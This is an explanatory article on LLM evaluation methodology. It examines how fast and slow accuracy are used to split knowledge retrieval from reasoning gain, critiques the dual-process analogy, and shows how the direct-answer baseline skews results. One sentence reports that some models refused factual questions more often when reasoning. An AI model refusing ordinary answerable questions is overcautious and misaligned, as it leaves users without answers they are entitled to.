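# Separating knowledge retrieval from reasoning adjustment in the evaluation of language models

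## What is being separated, and why

A large language model is a program that continues text, and people use it mainly to answer questions. Answering can involve both recalling stored information, such as the capital of a country or the symptoms of a disease, and working with that information, such as adding two numbers or ruling out a diagnosis. Researchers who test these models want to measure the two separately. In the best-known method, they ask each question twice, once for an immediate answer and once with written reasoning before the answer, and attribute the difference in accuracy to reasoning.

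A wrong answer to one question is enough to show the difficulty. Which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube? Euler died at 76 and a cube has six faces, so the answer is element 82, lead. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) put this question 128 times to Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, and allowed it no written reasoning. The model answered incorrectly every time.

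The score of 0 out of 128 doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have had the wrong age for Euler, or it may have had every fact and failed to chain them. A companion question narrows this down. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, the same model was right 128 times out of 128, so it had Euler's age and could add. That leaves the step from the sum to the name of the element. The model may have lacked the fact that element 82 is lead, or it may have failed to use the sum it had just computed to retrieve that fact. The failure to chain is much more likely, since any periodic table lists lead as number 82, but it would take one more question to be sure. Most benchmark questions don't come with companion questions like this.

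### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. According to Anthropic (2025), a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes, using strategies that it learned in training and that its developers mostly don't understand.

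Those computations use the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, an automatic procedure feeds the model a huge body of text and adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next token better. To predict what follows "the capital of France is", the weights have to link France with Paris somehow. A model's parametric knowledge is the information it holds in its weights, as opposed to information that a user puts in the prompt or a search tool fetches. The weights don't list facts in a table that one could open and check. With commercial models, whose weights are secret, an outsider can only ask questions and look at the answers.

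A model that has to answer at once must do all its work in the round that produces the first token of the answer. That round runs through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can follow one another. A chain of thought, meaning text in which the model works towards an answer before giving it, raises that limit. On the Euler question, the model could write that Euler died at 76, that 76 and 6 make 82, and that element 82 is lead, reading each line back in later rounds. The chain has two benefits, which people tend to conflate. It puts intermediate results where later rounds can use them, and it adds rounds of computation before the answer, whatever the words are. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, treat this extra computation as a possible cause of better answers in its own right.

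At first, users got a chain of thought by requesting one in the prompt. Many newer models have a built-in reasoning mode, in which they have been trained to write a long chain before the final answer without being asked. In hybrid models, a control token or an instruction turns this mode on or off. Gekhman and colleagues chose three hybrids because the weights are the same in both settings, so a difference in accuracy cannot come from a difference in what the weights hold. The method of asking twice, which compares a model with itself, depends on this. The model may still draw on different parts of its knowledge in the two settings. A fast answer, or direct answer, has no written reasoning before it, while a slow answer comes after a chain of thought.

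Scoring is simplest with multiple choice. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark MMLU, which has nearly 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In the paper's procedure, the prompt ends with "Answer:", and the evaluator reads off the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token. The most likely letter counts as the model's answer, and accuracy is the share of questions on which that letter is right. Random guessing scores 25%, about what the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored in 2020. An evaluator can also let the model write freely and pick the letter out of the text, and a slow answer requires a method like this. MMLU leaves the prompt largely to whoever runs the test, so scores from different sources are harder to compare than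 they look, as *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) points out.

One of the medical questions in MMLU concerns a man whose blood calcium is low after surgeons have removed his thyroid and tied off several vessels in the left side of his neck. The candidate must choose the damaged vessel that explains the low calcium. This requires inferring that the parathyroid glands have lost their blood supply and knowing that the artery that supplies them is a branch of the thyrocervical trunk. A model that picks the wrong letter loses one mark whether it failed to make the inference or didn't know the anatomy, and a model that guesses because it can do neither still gets the mark one time in four.

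### Why anyone would want the parts

Hendrycks and colleagues found an early, clear case of a model that had learned a rule but did not apply it. GPT-3 could complete the list of arithmetic operations in their proper order, starting with parentheses, but then gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2. No current model would make this mistake, but training GPT-3 on more text about the order of operations would hardly have helped.

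Separating retrieval from reasoning is useful in practice because the two kinds of failure have different remedies. If a fact is missing from the weights, developers can put more or better text into pretraining or build a larger model with room for more facts, both of which are expensive. If the model has the facts but fails to combine them, developers can work on the training that comes after pretraining, where models practise on problems with checkable answers, or simply let the model compute for longer before it answers.

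A division into knowledge and reasoning leaves out failures of recall, though. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may fail to answer Oasis, yet answer correctly when asked where Oasis played its first gig. The fact is then in the weights ("encoded", in the paper's terminology), but the model fails to recall it, or produce it when asked. An accuracy score does not distinguish this error from not knowing the fact at all.

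Language models often seem to fail to recall facts they have encoded. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had encoded a fact, they showed it the original passage up to the answer and had it supply the answer. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in different phrasings and in both directions. On this measure GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, the strongest in the study, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without a chain of thought they could not recall 25–33% of them. Wikipedia is about the most likely text to appear in a model's training data, so near-complete encoding may not extend to obscure matters elsewhere. The recall test is also strict, because a model passes on a fact only if it does well on all four questions about it, two of them reversed. A looser test would find fewer failures, but still too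 many to assume that every factual error means the fact is missing from the weights.

Calderon and colleagues look to later training and computation at answer time to fix failures of recall, though these are also the usual remedies for bad reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) lends this some support. It found that reasoning models do not, by default, reason their best when recalling a fact, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, can teach them to access their stored knowledge better. A developer therefore needs to distinguish at least three possible outcomes: the fact is missing, the fact is stored but out of reach, or the inference fails. A method that returns two numbers will have to count the second outcome under one of the others.

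### The analogy with fast and slow thinking

In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), three engineers at Tsinghua University, based their two measures on an analogy with human psychology. They had 15 models answer the same multiple-choice questions fast and slow. They use fast accuracy to measure "knowledge retrieval", and slow accuracy minus fast accuracy to measure "reasoning adjustment". They write that human cognition has these same two phases according to dual-system theory, and they hypothesise that language models do too. Their only reference for the theory is psychologist Daniel Kahneman's 2011 bestseller, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

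Dual-process theories hold that human thought is of two kinds, one quick and effortless and the other slow and deliberate. Kahneman calls them System 1 and System 2. In his account, System 1 continually produces impressions and intuitions, and System 2 mostly accepts them with little change but takes over when things get difficult. The analogy appeals to people who work with language models because a model that immediately answers with a letter resembles System 1, while one that writes at length before answering resembles System 2.

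But Kahneman does not equate System 1 with memory. His examples of automatic thinking in *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from the book, include naming the capital of France and answering 2 + 2, but also hearing hostility in a voice, reading a billboard, driving on an empty road and, for a chess master, finding a strong move. A master who finds a strong move in a new position is using a skill that long practice has made automatic, rather than recalling a stored move. System 2 also uses memory. Kahneman's examples of it include searching one's memory to identify a surprising sound and telling someone one's phone number. His account of working out 17 × 24, a model example of slow thinking, begins with retrieving from memory the method learned at school.

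Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define the two kinds of process more strictly than Kahneman does, and without reference to speed. They call them Type 1 and Type 2, having dropped Stanovich's earlier labels, System 1 and System 2, partly because those suggest just two systems in the brain. A Type 1 process is autonomous, which means that it runs whenever its trigger appears, and it makes little demand on working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about. Type 2 processes do need working memory, and they allow people to reason about a supposition while keeping it apart from what they believe. Autonomous processes tend to be fast, but Evans and Stanovich list the belief that fast processing must be Type 1 among the fallacies of the popular version of the theory. Type 1 includes some regulation of emotion, specialised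 modules that evolution may have supplied, implicit learning, and associations and rules that people have practised until they run automatically. Applying such a rule to a new case involves more than looking something up. Experiments by Bence Bago and Wim De Neys, described by Jarrett (2016) in *Your mind's fast and intuitive "System One" is capable of logic*, suggest that fast answers can even be logical ones.

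Yang and colleagues added the idea that fast answers are retrieval; it is not in the psychology they cite. Their method could still be valid, because a fast answer from a language model might consist of retrieval even though a fast answer from a person often does not, but this claim needs evidence from language models. The slow half of the analogy is better supported, at least on the definition that Evans and Stanovich give, because a chain of thought provides a place to keep intermediate results, which is roughly what working memory does for people. Yang and colleagues, who published the paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in March 2026, concede in their preprint that the method is simplified and may not fully capture what happens inside the models.

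The two numbers measure what their names suggest only if three assumptions hold. The first, which Yang and colleagues state outright, is that performance in the fast mode depends entirely on the capacity for knowledge retrieval. The uranium question casts doubt on this, since Opus 4.5 had to add two numbers to get it right and did so without writing anything down. Second, they assume that the slow answer revises the fast one, so that the chain of thought starts from the letter the model would have given at once and either keeps it or changes it. Third, they assume that any accuracy the chain adds comes from reasoning. Yet Gekhman and colleagues found that turning on the reasoning mode also helps with questions that ask for a single fact, which require almost no reasoning.

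## Fast accuracy, slow accuracy and the difference between them

Yang and colleagues used two prompts to turn the analogy into a measurement. In fast mode, they told the model to pick an option "without any reasoning" and to output exactly one letter, with no explanation or punctuation. In slow mode, they asked for a "systematic long thinking process" and a response in two parts. The model was to analyse the question, try out ideas, check its steps and go back over them under the heading Thought, then set out its answer under the heading Solution. QwQ 32B Preview, which writes a long chain of thought without prompting, received only the question in slow mode.

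In one example, a mathematics department has to assign 20 courses to 10 professors, two courses each, and the model must choose the number of possible assignments. In fast mode it outputs the letter A. In slow mode it writes several paragraphs explaining that there are 20! ways to order the courses and that the order of each professor's two courses doesn't matter, so it divides by 2 ten times and gets 20!/2¹⁰, which is also option A. Both answers are correct, so the question raises fast and slow accuracy equally and doesn't change the difference between them. The method therefore counts this problem as knowledge retrieval.

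Yang and colleagues compared each fast answer directly with the answer key, but had another language model, GLM-4-PLUS, judge whether the final choice in each slow answer was right. If the direct comparison was strict, adding a stray word to the right letter would have cost a model the mark only in fast mode, making the measured difference between slow and fast accuracy slightly too large.

### The arithmetic of the split

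Let $D$ be the set of questions and $|D|$ the number of questions in it. For a question $x$, $y^*$ is the right answer, $y_{\text{fast}}$ the model's fast answer and $y_{\text{slow}}$ its slow answer. The symbol $\mathbb{I}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so adding it up over all the questions counts the right answers. With $m$ standing for the mode, fast or slow, the accuracy in that mode is then:

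$$A_m = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\mathbb{I}(y_m = y^*), \qquad m \in \{\text{fast}, \text{slow}\}$$

Yang and colleagues use the two accuracies, $A_{\text{fast}}$ and $A_{\text{slow}}$, to define two capabilities, $C_{\text{KR}}$ for knowledge retrieval and $C_{\text{RA}}$ for reasoning adjustment:

$$C_{\text{KR}} := A_{\text{fast}}, \qquad C_{\text{KR}} + C_{\text{RA}} := A_{\text{slow}}$$

The sign := means "equals by definition". Subtracting one line from the other gives the reasoning gain, $\delta$:

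$$C_{\text{RA}} = \delta = A_{\text{slow}} - A_{\text{fast}}$$

These equations are definitions, so no experimental result could contradict them. Using a plus sign is also a choice, because it requires assuming that retrieval contributes exactly as much in slow mode as in fast mode.

A gain of four points could mean that the chain of thought fixed 4% of the answers and left the others alone, or that it fixed 20% and spoiled 16%. Yang and colleagues therefore divide the gain into corrections, $\delta_c$, and losses from overthinking, $\delta_o$:

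$$\delta_c = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\mathbb{I}(y_{\text{fast}} \neq y^*)\,\mathbb{I}(y_{\text{slow}} = y^*), \qquad \delta_o = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\mathbb{I}(y_{\text{fast}} = y^*)\,\mathbb{I}(y_{\text{slow}} \neq y^*)$$

Each product equals 1 only when both of its statements are true. So $\delta_c$ is the share of all questions that the model got wrong in fast mode and right in slow mode, and $\delta_o$ is the share that it got right in fast mode and wrong in slow mode. Questions with the same result in both modes cancel out, which leaves $\delta = \delta_c - \delta_o$.

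The size of each part depends on how many fast answers there were to correct or to spoil. Dividing by those numbers gives two rates. The correction rate, $r_c$, is the share of the wrong fast answers that become right, and the overthinking rate, $r_o$, is the share of the right fast answers that become wrong. Yang and colleagues write $|D_{\text{fast}}^{\text{false}}|$ for the number of wrong fast answers and $|D_{\text{fast}}^{\text{true}}|$ for the number of right ones, and arrive at:

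$$\delta = \frac{1}{|D|}\left(r_c\,|D_{\text{fast}}^{\text{false}}| - r_o\,|D_{\text{fast}}^{\text{true}}|\right) = r_c\,(1 - A_{\text{fast}}) - r_o\,A_{\text{fast}}$$

The last expression is the same formula in terms of fast accuracy, which makes it easier to use. (One intermediate line in the paper omits the factor $1/|D|$ and so gives counts where it should give shares, but the final formula is correct.)

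Take Qwen2.5 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on the MMLU benchmark. Its fast accuracy was 67.8% and its slow accuracy 71.8%, with 11.8% of questions corrected and 7.7% lost. Per 1,000 questions, that makes:

| | Right slow | Wrong slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right fast | 601 | 77 | 678 |
| Wrong fast | 118 | 204 | 322 |
| Total | 719 | 281 | 1,000 |

In its slow answers, the model corrected 118 of its 322 wrong fast answers, a correction rate of about 36.5%, and got 77 of its 678 right ones wrong, an overthinking rate of 11.4%. These counts give 719 right slow answers, one more than the published slow accuracy implies, because of rounding. The 195 changes between right and wrong produced a net gain of about 40 right answers. The slow answers averaged 568 tokens, so the model wrote roughly 14,000 tokens for each additional right answer.

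With 678 fast answers right and 322 wrong, the formula gives a positive gain only if the correction rate is more than 2.1 times the overthinking rate. Here it was 3.2 times as high. For a model with a fast accuracy of 90%, it would have to be at least nine times as high to avoid a loss, so strong models need to be very reliable in slow mode.

Thirteen of the 15 rows in the main results satisfy these equations, apart from rounding. The row for QwQ 32B does not, because it lists a gain of 7.9 points but lists both corrections and losses as 10.0, which would make the gain zero. The rates in the same row, 54.6% and 5.5%, imply corrections of about 12.2 points and losses of about 4.3, which differ by 7.9. The rates are therefore probably right and the two 10.0 figures wrong. Yang and colleagues left the row unchanged in the AAAI version.

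The row for Llama 1B, a small model from Meta, has a smaller inconsistency. Corrections of 17.9 points and losses of 17.3 should give a gain of 0.6 points, but the stated gain is 0.1. Calculating the corrections and losses from the row's rates gives 19.1 and 18.5. Perhaps some questions had no usable answer in one mode and were left out of part of the count.

### Gains by subject

Yang and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 series, plus QwQ, GLM 4 and Phi 4. Most of the models date from 2024, and none is larger than 70 billion parameters. The temperature was set to 0, so each model always produced the most likely next token. The models answered 14,042 questions from MMLU, 2,985 mathematical word problems from MathQA and 1,273 medical exam questions from MedQA. The researchers removed one wrong option at random from each MathQA question so that every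 question had four options, and they grouped MMLU's subjects into 13 domains.

The overall gain on MMLU was small, ranging from −3.9 points for Qwen 1.5B to 7.9 for QwQ 32B. It varied much more between domains. The average gain over the 15 models was 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics, 8.6 in chemistry and 4.4 in computer science. The domains ranked next, from economics down to engineering, had average gains between 2.3 and −0.2. The average was −0.9 in law, −1.4 in history and −3.0 in political science. Mathematics was among the top three domains for every model. Results on the other two benchmarks were similar, with the Qwen models gaining between 20.9 and 40.2 points on MathQA but between −8.5 and 14.3 on MedQA.

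The evidence that reasoning lowers accuracy in subjects like history is weaker than the averages suggest. Yang and colleagues argue that models fail in these subjects because they lack knowledge, which reasoning cannot supply, so a chain of thought only adds noise. But five models, the two smallest Qwens and the three Gemmas, account for almost all of the loss in political science, and the other ten average −0.3 points. Political science also has only 648 questions, so if a model's answers change between right and wrong on a fifth of them, chance alone can move its gain by about three points either way. In history, accuracy fell with reasoning in 11 models (the paper's text has 9), but mostly by two points or less. QwQ, the only model in the main results that reasons at length by default, gained 4.1 points in history and 10.5 in law.

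The positive half of the finding is solid. Mathematics might gain more only because its fast answers are so often wrong, which leaves more to correct. The accuracies for single subjects in the preprint's appendix can settle this, but they need relabelling first. The appendix's Qwen columns appear to carry the name of the next larger model, and the real QwQ column is missing. When the mathematics subjects are weighted by their number of questions, the columns headed 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and QwQ 32B show gains of 22.0, 25.8, 27.2, 19.9 and 13.7 points. In the main results, the 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B models have nearly the same gains (22.3, 25.8, 27.6, 20.0 and 13.9 points).

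The table for GLM and Phi has another fault: its labels are grouped by domain, but its figures seem to be in alphabetical order by subject. As printed, it shows a chain of thought raising GLM 9B's accuracy from 34% to 65% on questions about human sexuality, but those figures almost certainly belong to high-school mathematics.

With the Qwen columns relabelled, Qwen 7B's accuracy on high-school mathematics questions was 47% fast and 85% slow. In professional law it was 48% fast and 49% slow, although there was almost as much room to improve as in mathematics.

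Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) had already found this pattern in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which gathered 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain of thought brought a mean gain of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a program could solve by manipulating symbols), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, average performance was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it. They also ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found gains as large as 66.9 points on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, but little or nothing on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

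An equals sign is a crude marker, but it can identify calculations in any subject, while domain names can mislead. Almost half of the questions in Yang and colleagues' philosophy domain come from an MMLU subject called Moral Scenarios. Sprague and colleagues point out that each of these questions requires two separate judgements, and combining them is a small symbolic task. This may be why philosophy shows a gain of 1.8 points while law and history show losses.

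Reasoning mode still greatly improves newer models' accuracy on some symbolic tasks. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Gemma model on long lists of records. Turning on reasoning mode raised accuracy at counting the records in a category from 32% to 96% for Qwen and from 30% to 62% for Gemma. It also raised Qwen's accuracy at finding the record at a given position from 13% to 98%.

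Models have nothing left to gain from reasoning on easier symbolic tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) covers operations on single characters, such as testing whether a string is a palindrome. Gemma 4 31B scored essentially the same with and without reasoning on four tasks it had nearly mastered. Qwen3.6 27B did worse with reasoning, scoring 0.819 with it and 0.899 without it when given one worked example. Two years earlier, one might have predicted a large gain from reasoning based on the type of task alone.

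Results on factual knowledge have become less clear-cut. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, sorted 24 benchmarks in advance by whether they mainly demand knowledge or reasoning. Asking for a chain of thought raised the reasoning score of 14 of their 16 models and the knowledge score of 9, but only the change in reasoning was statistically significant. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 30 models on factual questions with reasoning mode off and on. Reasoning helped 18 of them and added 2.3 points on average, but the effect ranged from −11.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to +17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of the losses came from models that became more cautious when they reasoned and refused to answer more often. The benefit was largest for moderately hard facts and vanished for the most obscure. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues'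 view that reasoning cannot supply a missing fact, but not with the idea that reasoning cannot help on knowledge questions.

### Gains by size

In their abstract, Yang and colleagues state that larger models are better at both knowledge and reasoning, and that the improvement in knowledge is greater. (Their conclusion has it the other way round, apparently by mistake, since their figures support the abstract.) From Qwen 1.5B to Qwen 32B, fast accuracy rose by 25.6 points, from 53.9% to 79.5%, while the gain rose by only 5.4, from −3.9 to 1.5. The contrast is starker for the Llama models on MMLU:

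| Model | Fast accuracy | Gain (points) | Correction rate | Overthinking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 35.1% | 0.1 | 29.4% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3B | 52.4% | 3.5 | 35.9% | 25.9% |
| Llama 8B | 60.3% | 5.4 | 40.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama 70B | 81.1% | 1.3 | 38.1% | 7.2% |

The overthinking rate fell by 45.4 points between the smallest and the largest model, and the correction rate rose by 8.7 points. Yang and colleagues therefore call the reasoning of larger models much more "prudent" but only modestly more "intelligent". Some of Llama 1B's overthinking is probably due to guessing, since its fast accuracy is only ten points above chance and a lucky guess often won't repeat.

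One proposed explanation for the fall in overthinking is that larger models know more, so they bring fewer false statements into their chains of thought. This is plausible, but it undermines the separation of knowledge from reasoning. If better knowledge stops a model from changing right answers to wrong ones, it also raises the number that is supposed to measure reasoning.

A more basic problem is that fast accuracy caps the gain at $1 - A_{\text{fast}}$, because a model cannot correct more answers than it got wrong. Llama 1B could have gained up to 64.9 points on MMLU, but Llama 70B only 18.9. The larger model also has more right answers to lose. Larger models' better scores on the measure of knowledge therefore put them at a disadvantage on the measure of reasoning.

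From Llama 8B to Llama 70B, the gain fell from 5.4 to 1.3 points, so by Yang and colleagues' definition the larger model is the worse reasoner. Yet its overthinking rate was less than half as high, and its correction rate was almost the same, even though the questions left for it to correct must on the whole have been harder. If Llama 70B had kept Llama 8B's two rates, the formula would give it a gain of −6.5 points. By that comparison, its slow mode improved by nearly eight points, while the simple difference shows a decline of four. The calculation is artificial because the rates depend on which questions remain, but it shows that a falling gain need not mean worse reasoning.

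The ceiling on accuracy gains is easy to see in mathematics, where a chain of thought helps most. The accuracies below come from the Qwen2.5 models' baseline runs on MMLU's mathematics questions in an experiment on misleading hints. The last column is the gain divided by the largest possible gain.

| Model | Fast accuracy | Slow accuracy | Gain (points) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
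| Qwen 1.5B | 39% | 62% | 23 | 38% |
| Qwen 3B | 50% | 76% | 26 | 52% |
| Qwen 7B | 57% | 85% | 28 | 65% |
| Qwen 14B | 67% | 87% | 20 | 61% |
| Qwen 32B | 76% | 90% | 14 | 58% |

The gain halves from 28 points at 7B to 14 at 32B. The 32B model gets more questions right in both modes, so the smaller gain doesn't mean that it is half as good at mathematical reasoning. Slow accuracy had little room to rise above 85%, so most of the increase in fast accuracy reduced the gain. Reasoning, measured as a share of the possible gain, improves strongly up to 7B and then declines a little.

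That share is a fairer measure, but some large models still score low on it. On MMLU as a whole, Qwen 14B made 15% of its possible gain and Qwen 32B only 7%. The ceiling alone can't explain this; perhaps the remaining errors are mostly due to missing facts. Yang and colleagues' figures show that fast accuracy grows with size by more points than the gain does, but not that size improves knowledge more than reasoning.

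Wang and colleagues also found that knowledge scores rose with model size more reliably than reasoning scores. This gives the claim some independent support, because they compared scores on different benchmarks rather than subtracting one score from another. In the Gemma 3 series, the largest model was well ahead of the smallest on knowledge but only modestly ahead on reasoning. They warn that models of different sizes also differ in architecture and training data, so size may not be the cause. They also rescaled each kind of score from 0 for the lowest result to 1 for the highest, so equal differences on the two scales may represent different numbers of points.

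On harder mathematics, the gain stays roughly level as models grow. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters write chains of thought for MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They then replaced each chain with meaningless filler and made the model answer at once. Accuracy without the chain ranged from 13% to 33% and was highest for the largest model. The chain added between 52 and 60 percentage points at every size. Because the gain stayed level while the baseline rose, the chain closed more of the gap to perfect accuracy, from at most 69% of it for the model with the lowest baseline to at least 78% for the one with the highest. He, Fan and colleagues infer that larger models solve more problems in a single pass through the network. The method of Yang and colleagues would count those extra solutions as knowledge.

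Comparing gains with fast accuracy can also mislead, because the gain is slow accuracy minus fast accuracy. If a model happens to do badly in the fast run, its measured fast accuracy is too low and its gain too high. Across many models, these chance errors make weaker models appear to gain more, even if there is no real connection. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring accuracy with one set of prompt templates and the gain with another.

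The evaluators found that stronger models can gain more from a chain of thought than weaker ones. On MATH-500, across 29 open models, each additional point of direct-answer accuracy was associated with 1.07 additional points of gain over a forced baseline, in which the evaluators began the answer themselves and stopped the model a few words later. The figure was 0.03 with a requested baseline, in which they only asked the model to give the answer alone. On GSM8K, stronger models gained more against the forced baseline but less against the requested one.

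## How the direct answer is obtained

Those two results came from the same models and questions, but the evaluators used different methods to get the direct answers. One method allowed the models to reason before answering.

With a requested baseline, the evaluator asks for only the answer, but the model can still write more. A forced baseline limits this by having the evaluator write the start of the answer for the model and cut the reply off soon after. This works because words inserted at the start of a model's reply affect what follows in the same way as words the model produced itself.

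Ariel and colleagues required models to put every final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. For the forced baseline, they wrote the start of the command themselves and allowed at most 16 more tokens. In one MATH-500 question, Remmy wants to divide 10 by 2/3 and needs to know what number to multiply 10 by instead. The right answer is 3/2. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, told to "Give only the final answer, without any working", first wrote that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and reached 3/2 after 84 tokens. Under the forced baseline, the same model wrote 10 × 3/2, which is wrong. With a chain of thought, it took 218 tokens and answered correctly.

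On this question, a chain of thought scores the same as the requested answer and a full mark higher than the forced one. But the forced answer isn't good evidence of missing knowledge. It contains the right number, and the model seems to have calculated the result of Remmy's division instead of the number he should multiply by.

Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons with a direct-answer baseline and found that only four constrained the answer. In the other 16, the researchers asked for the final answer, showed the model examples that contained only answers, or gave no instruction about the answer.

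### Switches, empty blocks and restricted choices

Switching off a hybrid model's reasoning does not guarantee a direct answer. Hybrid models usually write their chain of thought in a thinking block, the part of the reply between an opening and a closing marker. With reasoning switched off, a model such as Qwen3 8B leaves this block empty and goes straight to its visible answer, where it can still write out its reasoning.

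*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen3 8B still wrote 958 tokens per answer on MATH-500 with thinking switched off, and got 82.9% right. With thinking switched on, it wrote 4,384 tokens per answer and got 92.8% right. A judge model detected reasoning in 92–100% of the switched-off outputs of three Qwen3 models. However, the prompt in the paper's example tells the model to reason step by step. The model may have been following that instruction, which weakens the evidence against the switch.

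Wang, Yang and colleagues trained one copy of a base model on a mixture of solutions with and without a thinking block, and another copy only on solutions without one. On MATH-500, the first copy averaged 2,971 tokens with thinking switched off, while the second averaged 430. The first was also more accurate, at 77% against 53%. So training a model to reason in one mode can also lead it to reason in the other.

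Telling a model to answer without reasoning reduces written reasoning but does not eliminate it. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave six models increasingly strict instructions. With thinking off and no further instruction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote out at least one reasoning step in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Across five models, a strict answer-only prompt raised the share of open-ended replies that contained only the answer from near zero to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. Written reasoning was rarest on yes/no questions and more common on multiple choice, and accuracy on both stayed fairly stable. When Lei and colleagues rewrote the same questions in different formats, models gave a bare answer more readily if the prompt listed the candidate answers.

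Ariel and colleagues, citing documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, report that these developers' current flagship models reason by default and no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. They don't name the models. To get a direct answer from one of these models, an evaluator has to ask for it or, if the interface permits, write the start of the reply.

Evaluators who have that control can go further than a 16-token limit. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) closed DeepSeek-R1's thinking block, began an answer field and let the model produce a single token. Another method is restricted decoding, in which the software allows only tokens that spell a permitted answer, so a four-option question always yields A, B, C or D. This is close to the original MMLU procedure of comparing the probabilities of the four letters. Restricted decoding removes unreadable answers, but it also hides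 how unlikely the model was to give a permitted answer. If the four letters together had a probability of 1%, the software would still return the most likely of them.

A single forced token can also hide how close the second most likely answer was in probability. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applied forced answering to forecasting questions and found that the model spread its probability over several candidates. On 67% of the test questions, the model's forced answer matched the answer it gave most often when responding freely.

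### How much the baseline matters

Ariel and colleagues' main panel had 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. Each model answered every question in three ways: with a chain of thought, directly when asked to, and directly when forced to. The evaluators turned off any built-in reasoning mode. The questions came from GSM8K, the 398 MATH-500 problems with numeric answers, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks that 28 of the models took. Because small changes in prompt format can change accuracy, the evaluators averaged the results for each condition over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates.

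A requested answer counted as long if it exceeded 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. On average, 43% of requested answers were long on GSM8K, 43% on MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

A long answer doesn't necessarily contain reasoning, so Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, checked a sample of 2,525 requested answers for steps that the question did not state. It found such steps in at most 1% of the short answers, and in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Its labels agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Multiplying the shares for long answers by the frequency of long answers suggests that models reasoned in writing in more than a quarter of the "direct" answers in mathematics and in about a seventh of those on BIG-Bench Hard.

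When asked for the answer alone, models sometimes reasoned at length anyway, and this improved their accuracy. On the MATH-500 questions where they did so, they were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% with a chain of thought. Where the requested answers were short, they were about as accurate as forced ones (24.3% and 27.9%). Models also wrote at length more often on harder questions, so reasoning tended to enter the baseline where it could help most.

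Rewording the request is a better test than these comparisons, which can't rule out some other difference between questions that invite a long answer and questions that don't. The model and the questions stay the same, and only the request changes. Ariel and colleagues tried four wordings of the sentence that asks for the final answer. In every model whose share of long answers varied by at least 20 points across the wordings, requested accuracy rose with that share, while forced accuracy stayed flat. They also tried two further requests on GSM8K. Every requested answer was long when the request didn't mention working, and a third were still long when it forbade working "under any circumstances". Average forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six requests.

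Models differ widely in how often they reason in their direct answers, so the requested baseline changes how they rank by gain from a chain of thought. If they all reasoned equally often, it would understate every gain but leave comparisons between models mostly intact. For every pair of models, Ariel and colleagues checked which gained more under each baseline. The order changed for about one pair in five on each benchmark (21% on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard). Near ties explain only some of these changes. On MATH-500, 314 pairs had gains more than five points apart under both baselines, and 50 of those changed order. Switching between two prompt templates under the same baseline changed the order of only 4–8% of pairs.

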